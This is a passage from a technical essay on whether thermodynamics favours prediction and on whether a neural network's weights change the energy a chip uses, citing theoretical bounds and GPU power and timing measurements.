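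For most patterns, even the smallest predictive memory holds some information about the past that never shows up in the future. Garner and colleagues concluded in 2017 that generators of such patterns must waste some energy, but their analysis excluded memories holding anything about the future that the past does not already determine. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* later removed this restriction. A generator can have such a memory if it chooses its symbols early and holds them in a buffer before writing them. With a long enough buffer, the minimum waste falls to zero or as close to zero as desired. For the example tape, a buffer of one symbol is enough. A larger memory can therefore waste less than the smallest one if the machine uses the extra memory to clear old information reversibly.

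The later paper also defines forecasters, which read a pattern without altering it and remember enough to be able to continue it with perfect statistical accuracy. When a forecaster reads one symbol at a time, its minimum waste is exactly the I_mem − I_pred of Still and colleagues, even though the later derivation makes no assumptions about mechanism. This agreement makes their theorem seem less likely to be an artifact of its setup.

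However, the bound gives little support to the idea that energy favours prediction. Every forecaster predicts perfectly by definition, so among forecasters the bound only ranks machines that predict equally well. It can even favour a less accurate system over a forecaster. On the example signal, a forecaster that remembers the last symbol has 0.37 nats of predictive information and 0.33 nats of nonpredictive memory. The two-state system with a mismatch cost of 4 k_B T predicts slightly worse, at 0.34 nats, but has less nonpredictive memory, at 0.27 nats.

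### Predicting further ahead

I_pred only concerns the next value of the signal. For longer forecasts, the relation between prediction and waste can reverse. Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde (2013), in *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing*, modelled a pool of receptors that bind a chemical whose concentration rises and falls regularly. Very fast receptors, which track the concentration closely, and very slow ones, which barely respond, both dissipate almost nothing. Receptors dissipate the most when they respond on about the same timescale as the signal.

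The fast receptors best predict the immediate future, in agreement with Still and colleagues. But slower and more wasteful receptors are better at predicting more than about a fifth of the signal's period ahead. A fast receptor registers the present concentration but not whether it is rising or falling. If the concentration is at its average, it could be at either its highest or its lowest a quarter of a period later. A slower receptor's state reflects an earlier part of the cycle, which removes the ambiguity. According to the model's formula for small oscillations, the best response speed for predicting a quarter of a period ahead is exactly the one that dissipates the most heat.

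The effect requires a signal whose past values help predict its future better than its present value alone. It disappears for a signal like the one in the two-state example, where only the latest value helps predict the next. Language meets the requirement because the next word depends on much more than the one before it.

Nicoletti and Busiello (2026), in *Universal thermokinetic decomposition of short-time information fluctuations*, studied how well the present state of a randomly fluctuating system predicts its state a moment later. Among systems with the same noise and the same share of time spent in each state, average predictability doesn't depend on how much energy they dissipate. In nonlinear systems, dissipation can make predictability more consistent from moment to moment. This result is about predicting a system's own future, not an outside signal, so it doesn't contradict the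 2012 theorem.

### Could physics favour prediction in general?

*On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation* (Ueltzhöffer, 2020) makes the strongest case for a general drive towards prediction. Dissipative adaptation is a theory by the physicist Jeremy England and colleagues about matter driven by an outside source of energy. According to the theory, among outcomes that have similar energy and are about equally easy to reach, those whose histories reliably dissipated more work are more likely. Flames and convection cells are familiar structures that form in energy flows and help to dissipate them.

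Ueltzhöffer argues that this tendency to favour dissipation is compatible with a drive towards efficiency, because such a structure also has to maintain itself. Without a supply of energy it would decay towards equilibrium, and the speed of that decay sets the minimum power needed to keep it going. The structure has to take this power from the same flow that it dissipates. A wasteful structure survives easily when the flow supplies far more than the minimum, but only an efficient one can last when the supply is barely enough. Even an efficient structure opens a channel for dissipation that would not exist without it, so the second law of thermodynamics still favours it over no structure at all.

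Ueltzhöffer then argues that the margin tends to shrink over time. The Sun dissipates nuclear energy, and its light supplies a smaller energy difference that life on Earth can run on. Living things in turn store energy that further structures can feed on. Each level has less energy left to harvest, but the energy needed to maintain a structure may not fall. The pressure for efficiency should therefore grow from level to level, and by the 2012 theorem, efficient systems that keep a memory have to predict.

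This argument addresses the zero-memory problem better than the theorem alone does. A structure that ignores its surroundings wastes no energy on memory, but it may fail to collect enough energy to survive if the supply varies over time and is easier to tap with some knowledge of its pattern. Prediction is worthwhile here for the same reason as in Still's engine with two temperatures.

The weak point in the argument is the step from efficiency to prediction. A structure with little work to spare gains from cutting any loss, and the loss from nonpredictive memory may be small, as in the last row of the table. Ueltzhöffer's claim is also conditional. He expects predictive structures to emerge in simulations that combine a variable energy source that is hard to tap, a system capable of very complex arrangements, and a supply of work only slightly greater than maintenance requires. He proposes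 these simulations but does not run them in the paper. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which draws on both the theorem and dissipative adaptation, also points out that neither specifies which of the distinctions a system could learn are relevant to it.

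## Applying the bound to a digital chip

To apply the theorem of Still and colleagues to a language model on a GPU, we treat the chip as the system and the stream of tokens it receives as the signal x. The state s is everything on the chip that changes from one token to the next: the activations, the stored results for earlier tokens, and the contents of registers and caches. The weights stay fixed during inference, so they are not part of the state, but they help determine which state follows from the current state and the incoming token.

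The minimum energy per token can therefore depend on the weights. Suppose each token carries two bits. The first bit stays the same throughout a text, as its language might, and the second is random for each token. If the weights make the state depend only on the first bit, all of the state's memory is predictive and the minimum energy is zero. If the weights make the state depend only on the second bit, the state holds one bit of nonpredictive memory and the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per token.

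In large language models even this difference may disappear. Mutual information measures whether a state determines a token, regardless of how hard it is to work out the token from the state. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which store results computed from every token they have read. These results differ from token to token whether the network is trained or has random weights, so someone who knew the weights could in principle recover the text from the stored results. Both networks then have the same I_mem and I_pred, and the theorem gives them the same minimum energy use, although only the trained network's outputs predict the text.

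### How small the minimum is

Nonpredictive memory can't exceed the information in the signal. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, so the bound is at most about 5 × 10^-20 joules per token. In the earlier estimate for a model with 8 billion weights, the arithmetic for one token took about 0.016 joules, at least 3 × 10^17 times the bound.

Treating the whole context as the signal raises the minimum energy. A context of 100,000 tokens carries at most 1.7 million bits. If all of that information became useless at once, the minimum would be 5 × 10^-15 joules, and the arithmetic for a single token uses 3 × 10^12 times as much. The information could all become useless at once only when the chip moves on to an unrelated text, because within one text the old tokens remain part of the new context.

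| Quantity | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 |
| Nonpredictive memory of one token, at most | 5 × 10^-20 |
| Flipping one bit in a multiplier | 1–5 × 10^-15 |
| Nonpredictive memory of a 100,000-token context, at most | 5 × 10^-15 |
| One multiply-add | 2 × 10^-12 |
| Arithmetic for one token | 0.016 |

Horowitz's table lists 0.2 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication, and the formula of Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues gives an average of 40 bit flips in the multiplier. Dividing the energy by the number of flips gives 5 × 10^-15 joules per flip. Arithmetic on recent chips takes roughly a fifth as much energy.

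A lower bound this far below the actual energy use cannot show which of two networks uses less. Each network's energy use is its bound plus some excess. If the two bounds differ by the full 5 × 10^-20 joules, the network with the lower bound is sure to use less energy only if the excesses agree to within one part in 3 × 10^17. At 8-bit precision, the arithmetic for one token involves around 600 billion bit flips, and one additional flip would use at least 20,000 times as much energy as the better network could save by having no nonpredictive memory.

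### How well the theorem's assumptions fit

In the theorem, changes in the signal do work on the system. On a chip, the power supply does the work and the clock determines when, while the voltages that encode an incoming token supply almost none of the energy. *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate* (Yoshino and Tokura, 2023) simulates a NAND gate, a basic logic circuit that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. In this model, the voltage sources do work whenever charge flows through the gate from one side of the supply to the other. With the supply on, the gate settles into a steady state in which current still flows, rather than into thermal equilibrium. A chip therefore dissipates energy even if its input never changes, whereas a system that meets the theorem's conditions would reach equilibrium and stop dissipating energy.

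One step in the derivation requires free energy to fall whenever the system relaxes, but a power supply can raise it instead. A version of the result still holds, because the second law also applies to systems with a power supply. While the signal is fixed, the chip must release at least k_B T of heat for every nat of entropy that its state loses. Adding this up over all steps gives the same minimum heat as before, k_B T times the sum of the erased information and the nonpredictive memory. But the heat above this minimum now includes nearly all the energy from the supply.

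The theorem also requires that the system not influence the signal. This holds while a language model reads a prompt, but not while it writes, because each token it produces becomes its next input. For example, if a model with random weights always picks the highest-scoring token, its state completely determines the next token. Its predictive information is then as high as it can be, although the model is useless at predicting real text. If successive tokens carry about the same amount of information, I_pred is at least as large as I_mem, and the formula gives a nonpredictive memory of zero or less.

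The way a chip stores bits is a more important difference than the condition that the system starts in equilibrium, which concerns only the beginning of the process. The two-state system in the previous section had energies of a few k_B T, while a logic circuit charges each of its internal connections, or nodes, to a fixed voltage. For a node with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad (10^-15 farads) at 0.7 volts, CV² is about 120,000 k_B T. This large margin keeps thermal noise from flipping bits. When the node discharges, its energy turns into heat whether or not the old bit would have helped to predict anything.

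### Mismatch cost

Other results in the thermodynamics of computation give better reasons to expect weights to affect energy use. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert showed in *Dependence of dissipation on the initial distribution over states* (2016) that the same physical process can waste different amounts of energy depending on how likely each of its starting states is. Yousef, Ansbacher and Wolpert (2026), in *Minimax entropy production for arbitrary processes*, write the average waste, in units of k_B T, as

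waste = D(p‖q) − D(Gp‖Gq) + R

p is the actual distribution of starting states, and q is the starting distribution for which the process wastes the least. G is the operation that the process performs, so Gp and Gq are the distributions at the end. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The two D terms together are the mismatch cost. R is the waste that would remain even if p equaled q.

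If a circuit that erases bits wastes the least energy when 0 and 1 are equally likely, its mismatch cost is 0.37 k_B T per erasure when 90% of the bits it receives are 0. This rises to 0.69 k_B T when all of them are 0. The second D term is zero in both cases because every bit ends up as 0.

A neural network's weights are among the operands that enter the multipliers, and they also influence the activations in later layers. Changing the weights therefore changes p, even though the circuits and the sequence of operations stay the same. So even in theory, two networks with the same architecture and precision need not use exactly the same amount of energy. But the physical construction of the circuit determines q, so a network's mismatch cost depends on how closely the bit patterns entering the circuit resemble q, not on how well the network predicts.

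Yousef and colleagues also calculated the smallest upper bound on the mismatch cost that an engineer can guarantee without knowing the inputs in advance. For an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, this bound is k_B T ln 3, or about 1.1 k_B T. Three of the four possible input pairs give the output 0, and the cost reflects the uncertainty about which of them occurred. For a circuit of many gates, they add the costs of the individual gates, although correlations between gates can increase the total.

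If a 16-bit multiply-add takes 3,000 gates (an assumption, since designs vary), a mismatch cost of 1.1 k_B T (about 4.5 × 10^-21 joules) in every gate adds up to about 10^-7 joules per token. This is less than 0.001% of the energy for arithmetic. Yoshino and Tokura found slightly lower values, from 2.4 to 3.5 × 10^-21 joules, for three of the four input pairs of their simulated gate. When both inputs were 1, the mismatch cost rose to 1.8 × 10^-20 joules because the output usually had to flip. Even if every gate had this value, the total would be about 0.003% of the energy for arithmetic.

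In his master's thesis, *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Machine Learning*, Beuseling (2021) estimated these costs for two tiny networks that he had trained to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. Each network had three inputs. One received inputs that he had transformed to remove the correlations between them, and the other received three of the original measurements.

| | Uncorrelated inputs | Original inputs |
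|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new data | 75% | 71% |
| Mismatch cost (nats) | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| Landauer cost (nats) | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Total heat (joules) | 4.1 × 10^-20 | 8.9 × 10^-20 |

The more accurate network released less heat, but the two networks had different inputs as well as different weights, so the comparison isn't evidence that accuracy saves energy. Beuseling attributes the higher mismatch cost to correlated inputs. At 2 picojoules per multiply-add, the 17 multiply-adds in such a network would use 3.4 × 10^-11 joules on a digital chip, several hundred million times either network's total.

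These small values do not limit how much weights can affect energy use on a real chip, because they assume gates with a favourable q. A CMOS node dissipates over 100,000 k_B T when it charges and discharges, and very little when its value stays the same, so the q that wastes the least energy is one in which the node almost never flips. With any other input distribution, the mismatch cost includes nearly the full energy of the flips. Under this definition, most of the 38% difference in power that Gregersen and colleagues measured on the A100 would count as mismatch cost. The theory then restates the switching term αCV²f, and the effect of real weights has to be measured.

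### The cost of building circuits from small parts

A chip carries out a large computation through many small circuits, each of which acts on a few bits independently of the rest. *Above and Beyond the Landauer Bound* (Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield, 2017) shows that this wastes energy when those bits are correlated with the rest. The minimum waste is k_B T times the mutual information, in nats, that the operation destroys between the bits it changes and the bits it leaves alone.

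Suppose a chip holds two copies of the same random bit and one circuit erases the second copy. The erasure removes the one bit of information the copies shared, so the circuit wastes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy. A device that controlled both copies could use the first to reset the second without waste. Chips that run neural networks often copy one activation to many multipliers and later overwrite the copies separately. The correlations among activations depend on the weights, so the weights also affect this waste.

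This modularity cost is more closely related to prediction than mismatch cost is. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield found that a machine that extracts work from a patterned input avoids modularity cost if its internal states are predictive of that input. A machine that generates a pattern needs states that retain information about its past output. But a GPU extracts no work from the text it reads, so it can't gain energy by predicting the next word.

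The modularity cost is at most k_B T ln 2 per bit the circuit erases. Assuming that a digital chip discards 16 bits in every operation, Tkachenko estimates the Landauer cost of a language model with 65 billion weights at about 10^-8 joules per token, compared with about 1 joule on current hardware. Wolpert and Kolchinsky noted in *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (2018) that when the actual inputs differ from q, a circuit of separate gates can release less heat than a device that performs the whole computation at once.

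The layout of a circuit can also change its minimum waste. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) compares two circuits that check whether n random bits are all 1. The waste grows at least in proportion to n in a tree of AND gates with few layers, but stays below a fixed limit in a slower chain that processes one input after another. This result is relevant to engineers who design a circuit for one function. But a GPU uses the same multipliers for every network, so changing the weights changes only the bits that enter them.

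Clock-driven computers have a higher minimum energy use, which also depends on the function they compute. According to Boyd, Riechers and colleagues (2021), in *Time Symmetries of Memory Determine Thermodynamic Efficiency*, the clock signal in a modern computer is the same forwards and backwards in time, which rules out the finely shaped control that would allow irreversible operations without wasted energy. If the memory stores bits in a form that time reversal leaves unchanged, such as electric charge, a change of state dissipates about k_B T × ln(1/ε), where ε is the probability of an error, unless repeating the operation would undo the change. Swapping two bits avoids this loss because a second swap restores them, but resetting a bit from 1 to 0 incurs it because a second reset leaves the bit at 0.

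The minimum energy grows only slowly as computation becomes more reliable. With one error in 10^25 operations, ln(1/ε) is about 58, and a single bit flip in a multiplier still takes about 4,000 times the minimum energy for that error rate. Flipping a bit still takes several hundred thousand times the Landauer limit, although Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield expected in 2017 that digital technology would come close to that limit in the near future.

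### Hardware in which the weights matter more

Thermodynamic limits would matter more for hardware whose total energy use was closer to them. One proposed design, the thermodynamic computer, uses thermal fluctuations as part of the computation. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a digital network uses about 5 × 10^12 k_B T to classify one handwritten digit, while a thermodynamic computer could do it with about 10^5 k_B T. Each image in the standard dataset of such digits contains at most 6,272 bits (784 pixels of 8 bits each), so a machine's nonpredictive memory could account for at most about 4,300 k_B T. The thermodynamic computer's estimated energy use is about 23 times this highest possible bound, compared with over a billion times for the digital network.

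On such a machine, networks that retain less information about their inputs could save a noticeable amount of energy. But if the digits arrive in random order, no image helps to predict the next one, so all the machine's memory is nonpredictive. The bound would then be lowest if the machine retained as little of the image as possible, even though it has to retain some of it to identify the digit.

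In analogue arrays, weights affect energy use even when it is far above the thermodynamic limit. These circuits store each weight as a conductance G, the current a component carries per volt. Applying an input voltage V produces a current GV, the product of the input and the weight, and the component draws power V²G. For example, with inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, conductances of 2 and 1 microsiemens draw 0.09 microwatts in total. Swapping the two conductances reduces this to 0.06 microwatts, although the array still performs two multiplications, so you can't predict the difference by counting operations.

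*Machine Learning Without a Processor* (2023) reports that the connections of an analogue network dissipated 151 microwatts after it learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For a group of 29 other tasks, they dissipated 345 ± 72 microwatts. The tasks differ in their input voltages as well as in the learned conductances, so the differences in power can't be attributed to the weights alone. But step 3 still fails for this kind of hardware, because each connection dissipates V²G, which depends on its learned conductance G. Step 4 can still hold, because the power depends on the sizes of the conductances and voltages, not on whether the outputs predict anything.

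Not all analogue hardware has to work this way. Tkachenko's elastic network needs no work in the infinitely slow limit, whatever its weights, because it has only one stable state for any input, and this state shifts smoothly as the input changes. A digital bit has two stable states, and erasing it dissipates at least Landauer's minimum energy because the two states must be merged. Tkachenko's result is consistent with the theorem of Still and colleagues, because when a signal changes slowly enough, almost all the information the state holds about the present input also applies to the next one.

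Tkachenko estimates that a network running at its fastest useful speed needs at least about k_B T of work for each unit in its widest layer. He simulated a small network that classified handwritten digits. When the network ran slowly, its work came within 4% of the theoretical minimum. Its accuracy fell to chance once the work dropped below the level of thermal noise.

For a language model with 65 billion weights, Tkachenko estimates a minimum of about 10^-14 joules per token at that speed. This is 10^14 times less than current hardware uses, but still about 200,000 times the most energy that nonpredictive memory of one token could require. The estimate leaves out the energy for control, memory and data conversion, which dominates in real devices. Tkachenko's model also does not cover attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens.

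## Power measurements in which only the numbers change

Switching energy depends on flips, so the order in which bits pass along a wire affects how much energy they use. Suppose a wire carries one bit per clock cycle for eight cycles. The wire flips once if the bits are 00001111 and seven times if they are 01010101. Both sequences contain four ones, but the second charges the wire four times instead of once, so it draws four times as much switching energy from the supply. Sorting the bits of the second sequence turns it into the first.

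A multiplier contains thousands of wires, and which ones flip depends on how each pair of operands differs from the previous pair. If both operands stay the same for many cycles, almost no wires flip. If one operand stays at zero, the intermediate products are all zero, so most wires don't flip even when the other operand changes. A constant nonzero operand prevents fewer flips, because the intermediate products still change with the other operand.

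On a GPU, it is hard to work out which numbers follow each other through a given multiplier, because the software cuts each matrix into tiles, thousands of multipliers work at once, and each alternates between several streams of work. Researchers have therefore mostly filled matrices with simple patterns and measured the power draw.

### Constant matrices and random ones

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) measured the power of an A100 in the Perlmutter supercomputer for *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*. They multiplied two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices of 64-bit floating-point numbers 100 times in a row. In one version, every entry of the first matrix was 2 and every entry of the second was 0.5. In the other, every entry was a separate random number between 0 and 1. The last two rows of the table follow from their measurements.

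| | Constant entries | Random entries |
|---|---|---|
| Average power (watts) | 239 | 398 |
| Speed (trillion FLOPs per second) | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Energy per FLOP (pJ) | 12.3 | 21.4 |
| Energy per matrix multiplication (joules) | 108 | 188 |

Multiplying the random matrices took 67% more power than multiplying the constant ones and ran about 4% slower, so each operation used about 1.74 times as much energy. The constant matrices still took 239 watts, partly because of static power and control circuits. Every product was 1, so the running sums also kept changing, rising by one at each step.

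Bhalachandra and colleagues then made half the entries random and the other half zero, and varied only the arrangement. Power rose as they arranged the random entries in narrower stripes. With the finest stripes, the half-zero matrices drew as much power as fully random ones. When they replaced the random entries with a single repeated number, power fell sharply, and even the finest stripes reached only about three quarters of the GPU's power limit. A fine checkerboard of that number and zeros came close to the limit, because neighbouring entries always differed. They concluded that power depends less on the values in a matrix than on how they change from one row or column to the next.

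The two bit sequences above suggest the same result. But the GPU's power limit weakens the comparison between half-empty and full matrices. This A100 had a limit of 400 watts, and the fully random matrices already drew 398, so the readings had almost no room to rise. A half-empty matrix could draw as much power as a full one and still use less energy by finishing sooner. The researchers published no speeds for these patterns, so we can't rule this out.

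They also repeated the first test on 64 cores of an AMD server processor. It drew 188 watts with random matrices, 19% more than the 158 watts it drew with constant ones, and the running time hardly changed. The effect is smaller, as we'd expect from an ordinary processor, which spends much of its energy handling instructions.

### Which patterns lower power

Gregersen and colleagues, who found that power differed by up to 38% at equal speed, measured many more patterns. They tested four data types: 32-bit floating point, 16-bit floating point, 8-bit integers, and 16-bit floating point on tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix circuits. For each pattern they averaged over ten random seeds, with 10,000 multiplications per seed, or 20,000 on the tensor cores. Both input matrices followed the same pattern but used different seeds. Power readings shifted by up to 10 watts when the cloud provider's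 virtual machine changed, so they ran everything on one machine.

| Change to both matrices | Effect on power |
|---|---|
| Widening the spread of normally distributed values around zero | No significant change |
| Raising the mean while keeping the spread at 1 | Can lower it for floating point |
| Drawing all entries from a small set of values | Lower |
| Randomising more bits of constant matrices | Higher |
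| Sorting the entries | Can lower it |
| Sorting so that the lowest values of both matrices meet | Lower still |
| Replacing entries with zeros | Lower |
| Setting the first or last bits of every entry to zero | Can lower it |
| Adding zeros to sorted floating-point matrices | Higher at first, with a peak at 30–40% zeros |

The number format helps explain why the mean affects power and the spread does not. Doubling every floating-point number adds one to its exponent and leaves its sign and fraction unchanged, so the bits remain about as varied as before. But 16-bit numbers with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1 are all positive and share the same exponent. The format can only represent steps of 0.5 in this range, so nearly all the entries take one of 13 values.

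vLLM's developers found that 8-bit weights from a narrow range around zero let GPUs run faster, which seems to conflict with the first row of the table. The precision probably accounts for the difference. In one common 8-bit floating-point format, the smallest positive number is about 0.002, so nearly all values between −0.001 and 0.001 round to zero unless the software rescales them first. The narrow range would then produce a matrix made up mostly of zeros. At 16 bits, the same range still contains thousands of distinct numbers.

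The last row of the table shows that zeros don't always save power. In a sorted matrix, each number is similar to the one before it. Scattered zeros interrupt the sequence, so the circuits have to switch to zero and back. Power falls only when zeros are common enough to follow each other.

Gregersen and colleagues repeated four of the experiments at 16-bit precision on three other Nvidia GPUs. The V100 and H100, both data-centre GPUs, followed the same trends as the A100. The Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation card, showed smaller changes. It throttled with the original matrices, so they used 512-by-512 matrices instead.

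Gregersen and colleagues hypothesize that bit flips explain the differences in power, but nobody counted flips in these experiments. As proxies, they calculated the share of ones in the entries and how closely the bits of multiplied pairs agreed. In the floating-point experiments, fewer ones and closer agreement tended to go with lower power, though not consistently. Neither proxy accounts for the order in which numbers reach a circuit, and order alone can change the number of flips, as it did with 00001111 and 01010101. The inconsistent correlation is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. The stripes and checkerboards of Bhalachandra and colleagues are better evidence for it, because they changed the arrangement while holding the share of zeros constant.

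### From a power difference to a speed difference

Suppose a GPU has a power limit of 400 watts, static power of 100 watts and a top clock frequency of 1.4 gigahertz. Processing one set of numbers takes 200 nanojoules of switching energy per cycle. At the top frequency the GPU draws 280 + 100 = 380 watts, so it runs at full speed. Processing another set takes 250 nanojoules per cycle, which would bring the total to 350 + 100 = 450 watts at the top frequency. The GPU therefore throttles to 1.2 gigahertz, where it draws 300 + 100 = 400 watts.

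A job that takes one second with the first set takes 1.17 seconds with the second. The first run uses 380 joules and the second uses 467, or 23% more, although the power readings differ by only 5%. Comparing power alone on a throttling chip therefore understates the difference in energy. Real chips also lower their voltage along with the clock, so each flip uses less energy and the actual slowdown would be somewhat smaller.

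Horace He (2024), in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data! [short]*, came across this effect by accident. In 2022 he was comparing two Nvidia software libraries for matrix multiplication on an A100. The first reached 258 trillion FLOPs per second and the second 288, but the second library's own benchmark filled its matrices with whole numbers. When he gave both libraries the same random numbers, the second library dropped to 257. With matrices of zeros, the GPU reached 295.

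His A100 had a power limit of 330 watts. At the measured speeds, multiplying two 8192-by-8192 matrices takes 4.3 milliseconds with random numbers and 3.7 with zeros. If the GPU ran at its limit with random numbers, each multiplication used 1.41 joules. With zeros, each used at most 1.23 joules, because the GPU could not exceed the limit. In that case, using zeros reduced the energy by at least 13%, and by more if the GPU ran below its limit with zeros.

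Horace He also tested whether throttling was the cause. When he lowered the power limit, the speed advantage of zeros grew, as expected if limited power slows the random case. (At 100 watts, the lowest setting, the trend reversed, perhaps because even zeros then needed more power than the limit allowed.) Next he fixed the limit at 200 watts and lowered the clock frequency. The advantage shrank, and at the lowest frequencies both matrices ran at the same speed. If the GPU had been skipping the multiplications by zero, the zeros would have stayed faster at every frequency. His benchmark code (posted under the username Chillee) runs the matrices in random order and takes the median of ten rounds, so gradual warming of the chip is unlikely to explain the results.

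He also concluded that whether a GPU reaches its advertised speed can depend on the numbers it receives. Nvidia's figure of 989 trillion FLOPs per second for the H100 is based on a clock of 1.83 gigahertz, but the GPU could not sustain that clock on large multiplications in his tests, which used a lower power limit than the H100's standard 700 watts.

Ujeniya's *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU* compares three GPUs using matrices filled with random numbers, consecutive numbers or a constant. Changing the numbers affected speed on some GPUs and power draw on another. On the A40, all three fills drew the full 300 watts, but the constant ran fastest and the random numbers slowest. On the A100, the clock stayed at 1,410 megahertz, and power draw varied with the fill. An H100 that the computing centre had limited to 500 watts throttled, and random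 numbers again ran slowest.

On the A40, Ujeniya found that the random matrices caused less traffic to main memory than the constant ones, even though the program was the same. On the A100, where the clock did not change, the traffic was the same for every fill. His explanation is that the clock frequency affects how often the processor finds data still in the cache. If he is right, the values can slightly change the number of bits moved, which the earlier energy estimate treated as fixed.

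### Running time as a measure of energy

When a GPU stays at its power limit P_cap, its running time t follows from the energy E of the job:

t ≈ E / P_cap

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, built a method for speeding up matrix multiplication on this relation. Their energy model resembles the counting formula used earlier, with one addition:

E = P_background × t + Σ v² × (e × n)

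Here n is the number of events of one kind, such as tensor-core operations or byte transfers along a particular path, and e is the energy of one such event at the top clock frequency. The factor v, which depends on the clock frequency, is the voltage of that part of the chip relative to its voltage at the top frequency. The model then finds the clock frequency at which average power equals the limit.

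Because of the voltage factor, an energy saving does not turn fully into speed. If a job needs less energy per cycle, the GPU can raise its clock, but a higher clock requires a higher voltage, so each remaining event uses more energy than before.

Liu and colleagues wrote a program that multiplies 8192-by-8192 matrices at 8-bit precision on Nvidia's B200, with a power limit of 1,000 watts. It took 0.6% more clock cycles than Nvidia's best version but used 5.6% less energy, mostly because it moved less data. The lower energy use let the chip run at a higher clock speed within the power limit, so the program finished about 5% sooner.

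The error figures from Liu and colleagues also bear on step 2 of the argument, the claim that the operations fix nearly all the energy. An estimate that assigned a fixed energy to each FLOP was wrong by 5.9% on average and by 25% at worst. Their full model had an average error of 0.69%, although it has no term for the values of the operands. However, they used normally distributed numbers, and they state that the model must be recalibrated for other distributions because power depends on the operands. Step 2 therefore needs a condition: counts of operations and data transfers can predict energy to within about 1% on average, provided that the distribution of the operands stays the same.

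### Changing only the weights

Most of these experiments changed both input matrices. A network's weights fill only one of them, so the results could exaggerate the effect of weights alone. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) tested that effect more directly by changing only the weights.

Developers at the Allen Institute for AI were writing software to train mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. One of two methods for moving data between GPUs seemed to make the experts' arithmetic faster. But one test used normally distributed random weights, while the other used whatever values were already in memory. The speed difference disappeared once both tests used the same kind of weights.

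Tao and colleagues then reproduced the effect in a small benchmark on an Nvidia B300. They timed one large multiplication and a grouped one, in which eight weight matrices were each multiplied by their own share of the input. Both required the same number of FLOPs at 16-bit precision.

| Weights | Grouped multiplication (milliseconds) | Single multiplication (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 31.1 | 24.7 |
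| Uniformly distributed | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| One magnitude, random signs | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| One constant | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| All zeros | 18.9 | 19.4 |

Zero weights cut the time by 39% in the grouped multiplication and 21% in the single one. A constant weight cut it by 34% in the grouped multiplication but had almost no effect in the single one. The weak effect in the single multiplication makes some sense, because the intermediate products can still flip when the activations change if the constant isn't zero. That doesn't explain the large effect in the grouped one. The two programs may send the numbers through the circuits in different orders.

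Tao and colleagues are careful not to name a cause. They timed five calls for each case in a single run and did not record power or clock frequency. In a separate stress test, they drove B300s to their power limit with multiplications of various shapes. The median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz, and speed fell from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion FLOPs per second. So the hardware slows down at its power limit, but the stress test did not vary the weights, and nobody knows whether the original benchmark reached that limit.

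The benchmark's short duration adds to the uncertainty. Each case consisted of two warm-up calls and five timed ones, and lasted less than a quarter of a second. Liu and colleagues found that a B200 starting from idle can draw about 1,100 watts, above its normal limit, for the first few hundred milliseconds, and that programs run 13% to 21% faster during that time than afterwards. If the B300 behaves similarly, the measured times may not match those of a long training run.

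Data compression is another possible explanation, since some Nvidia GPUs can transfer repetitive data in fewer bytes. However, programs have to request that feature, and the benchmark did not. Ujeniya also found no compression in the A40's cache. Throttling caused by switching activity remains the most likely explanation, but Tao and colleagues claim only that the weights changed the time.

The first two rows of the table are the most relevant to realistic networks, because weights are commonly initialized from a normal or uniform distribution. The times for these two differed by only 2% in the grouped case and about 4% in the single case, far less than either differed from the time for zeros. Some of the difference between the two distributions could be noise, since there was only one run.

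### How much trained weights could matter

None of these studies measured a trained network, and nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the power the same chip draws when it runs the same network with trained weights and with random ones. The measurements show that operands can change energy use by tens of per cent, but they give only indirect evidence about how much training changes it.

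Trained weights don't usually resemble the patterns that have large effects. They tend to cluster around zero in a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and they aren't sorted. A large layer also contains millions of them, so unusual sequences tend to average out. If the learned structure does not produce long runs of similar numbers, a trained weight matrix should cause about as many bit switches as a random one with the same distribution. Gregersen and colleagues found no significant effect from the spread of such a distribution, so a network whose weights grew during training might use about the same power as before.

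This inference is weaker for activations. The weights determine the activations of every layer after the first, and these need not be bell-shaped. They may contain many zeros, which lowered power in most of the tests. A trained network and a random one could therefore differ in power mainly because of their activations, and a test that fills both matrices with synthetic numbers can't detect that.

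The experiments also cover only part of the chip's work. Gregersen and colleagues multiplied 2048-by-2048 matrices. At 16 bits per number, each matrix takes up about 8 megabytes, so both inputs fit in the A100's 40-megabyte cache. Their 16-bit results therefore mostly reflect arithmetic and short-distance data movement. When a language model serves a single user, reading the weights from main memory takes far more energy than the arithmetic, and none of these studies isolated how bit patterns affect the energy used by those reads.

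The results give some indication about prediction at the extremes. Zero weights use the least energy, and a layer of zeros gives the same output for every input. A layer whose weights are all equal does only slightly better, because each output is the same multiple of the sum of the inputs. Neither layer can predict much, so saving energy here favours networks that make little or no use of their inputs, much as the thermodynamic bound is lowest for a system with no memory. These cases give little evidence about two useful networks that differ slightly in accuracy, which step 4 also concerns.

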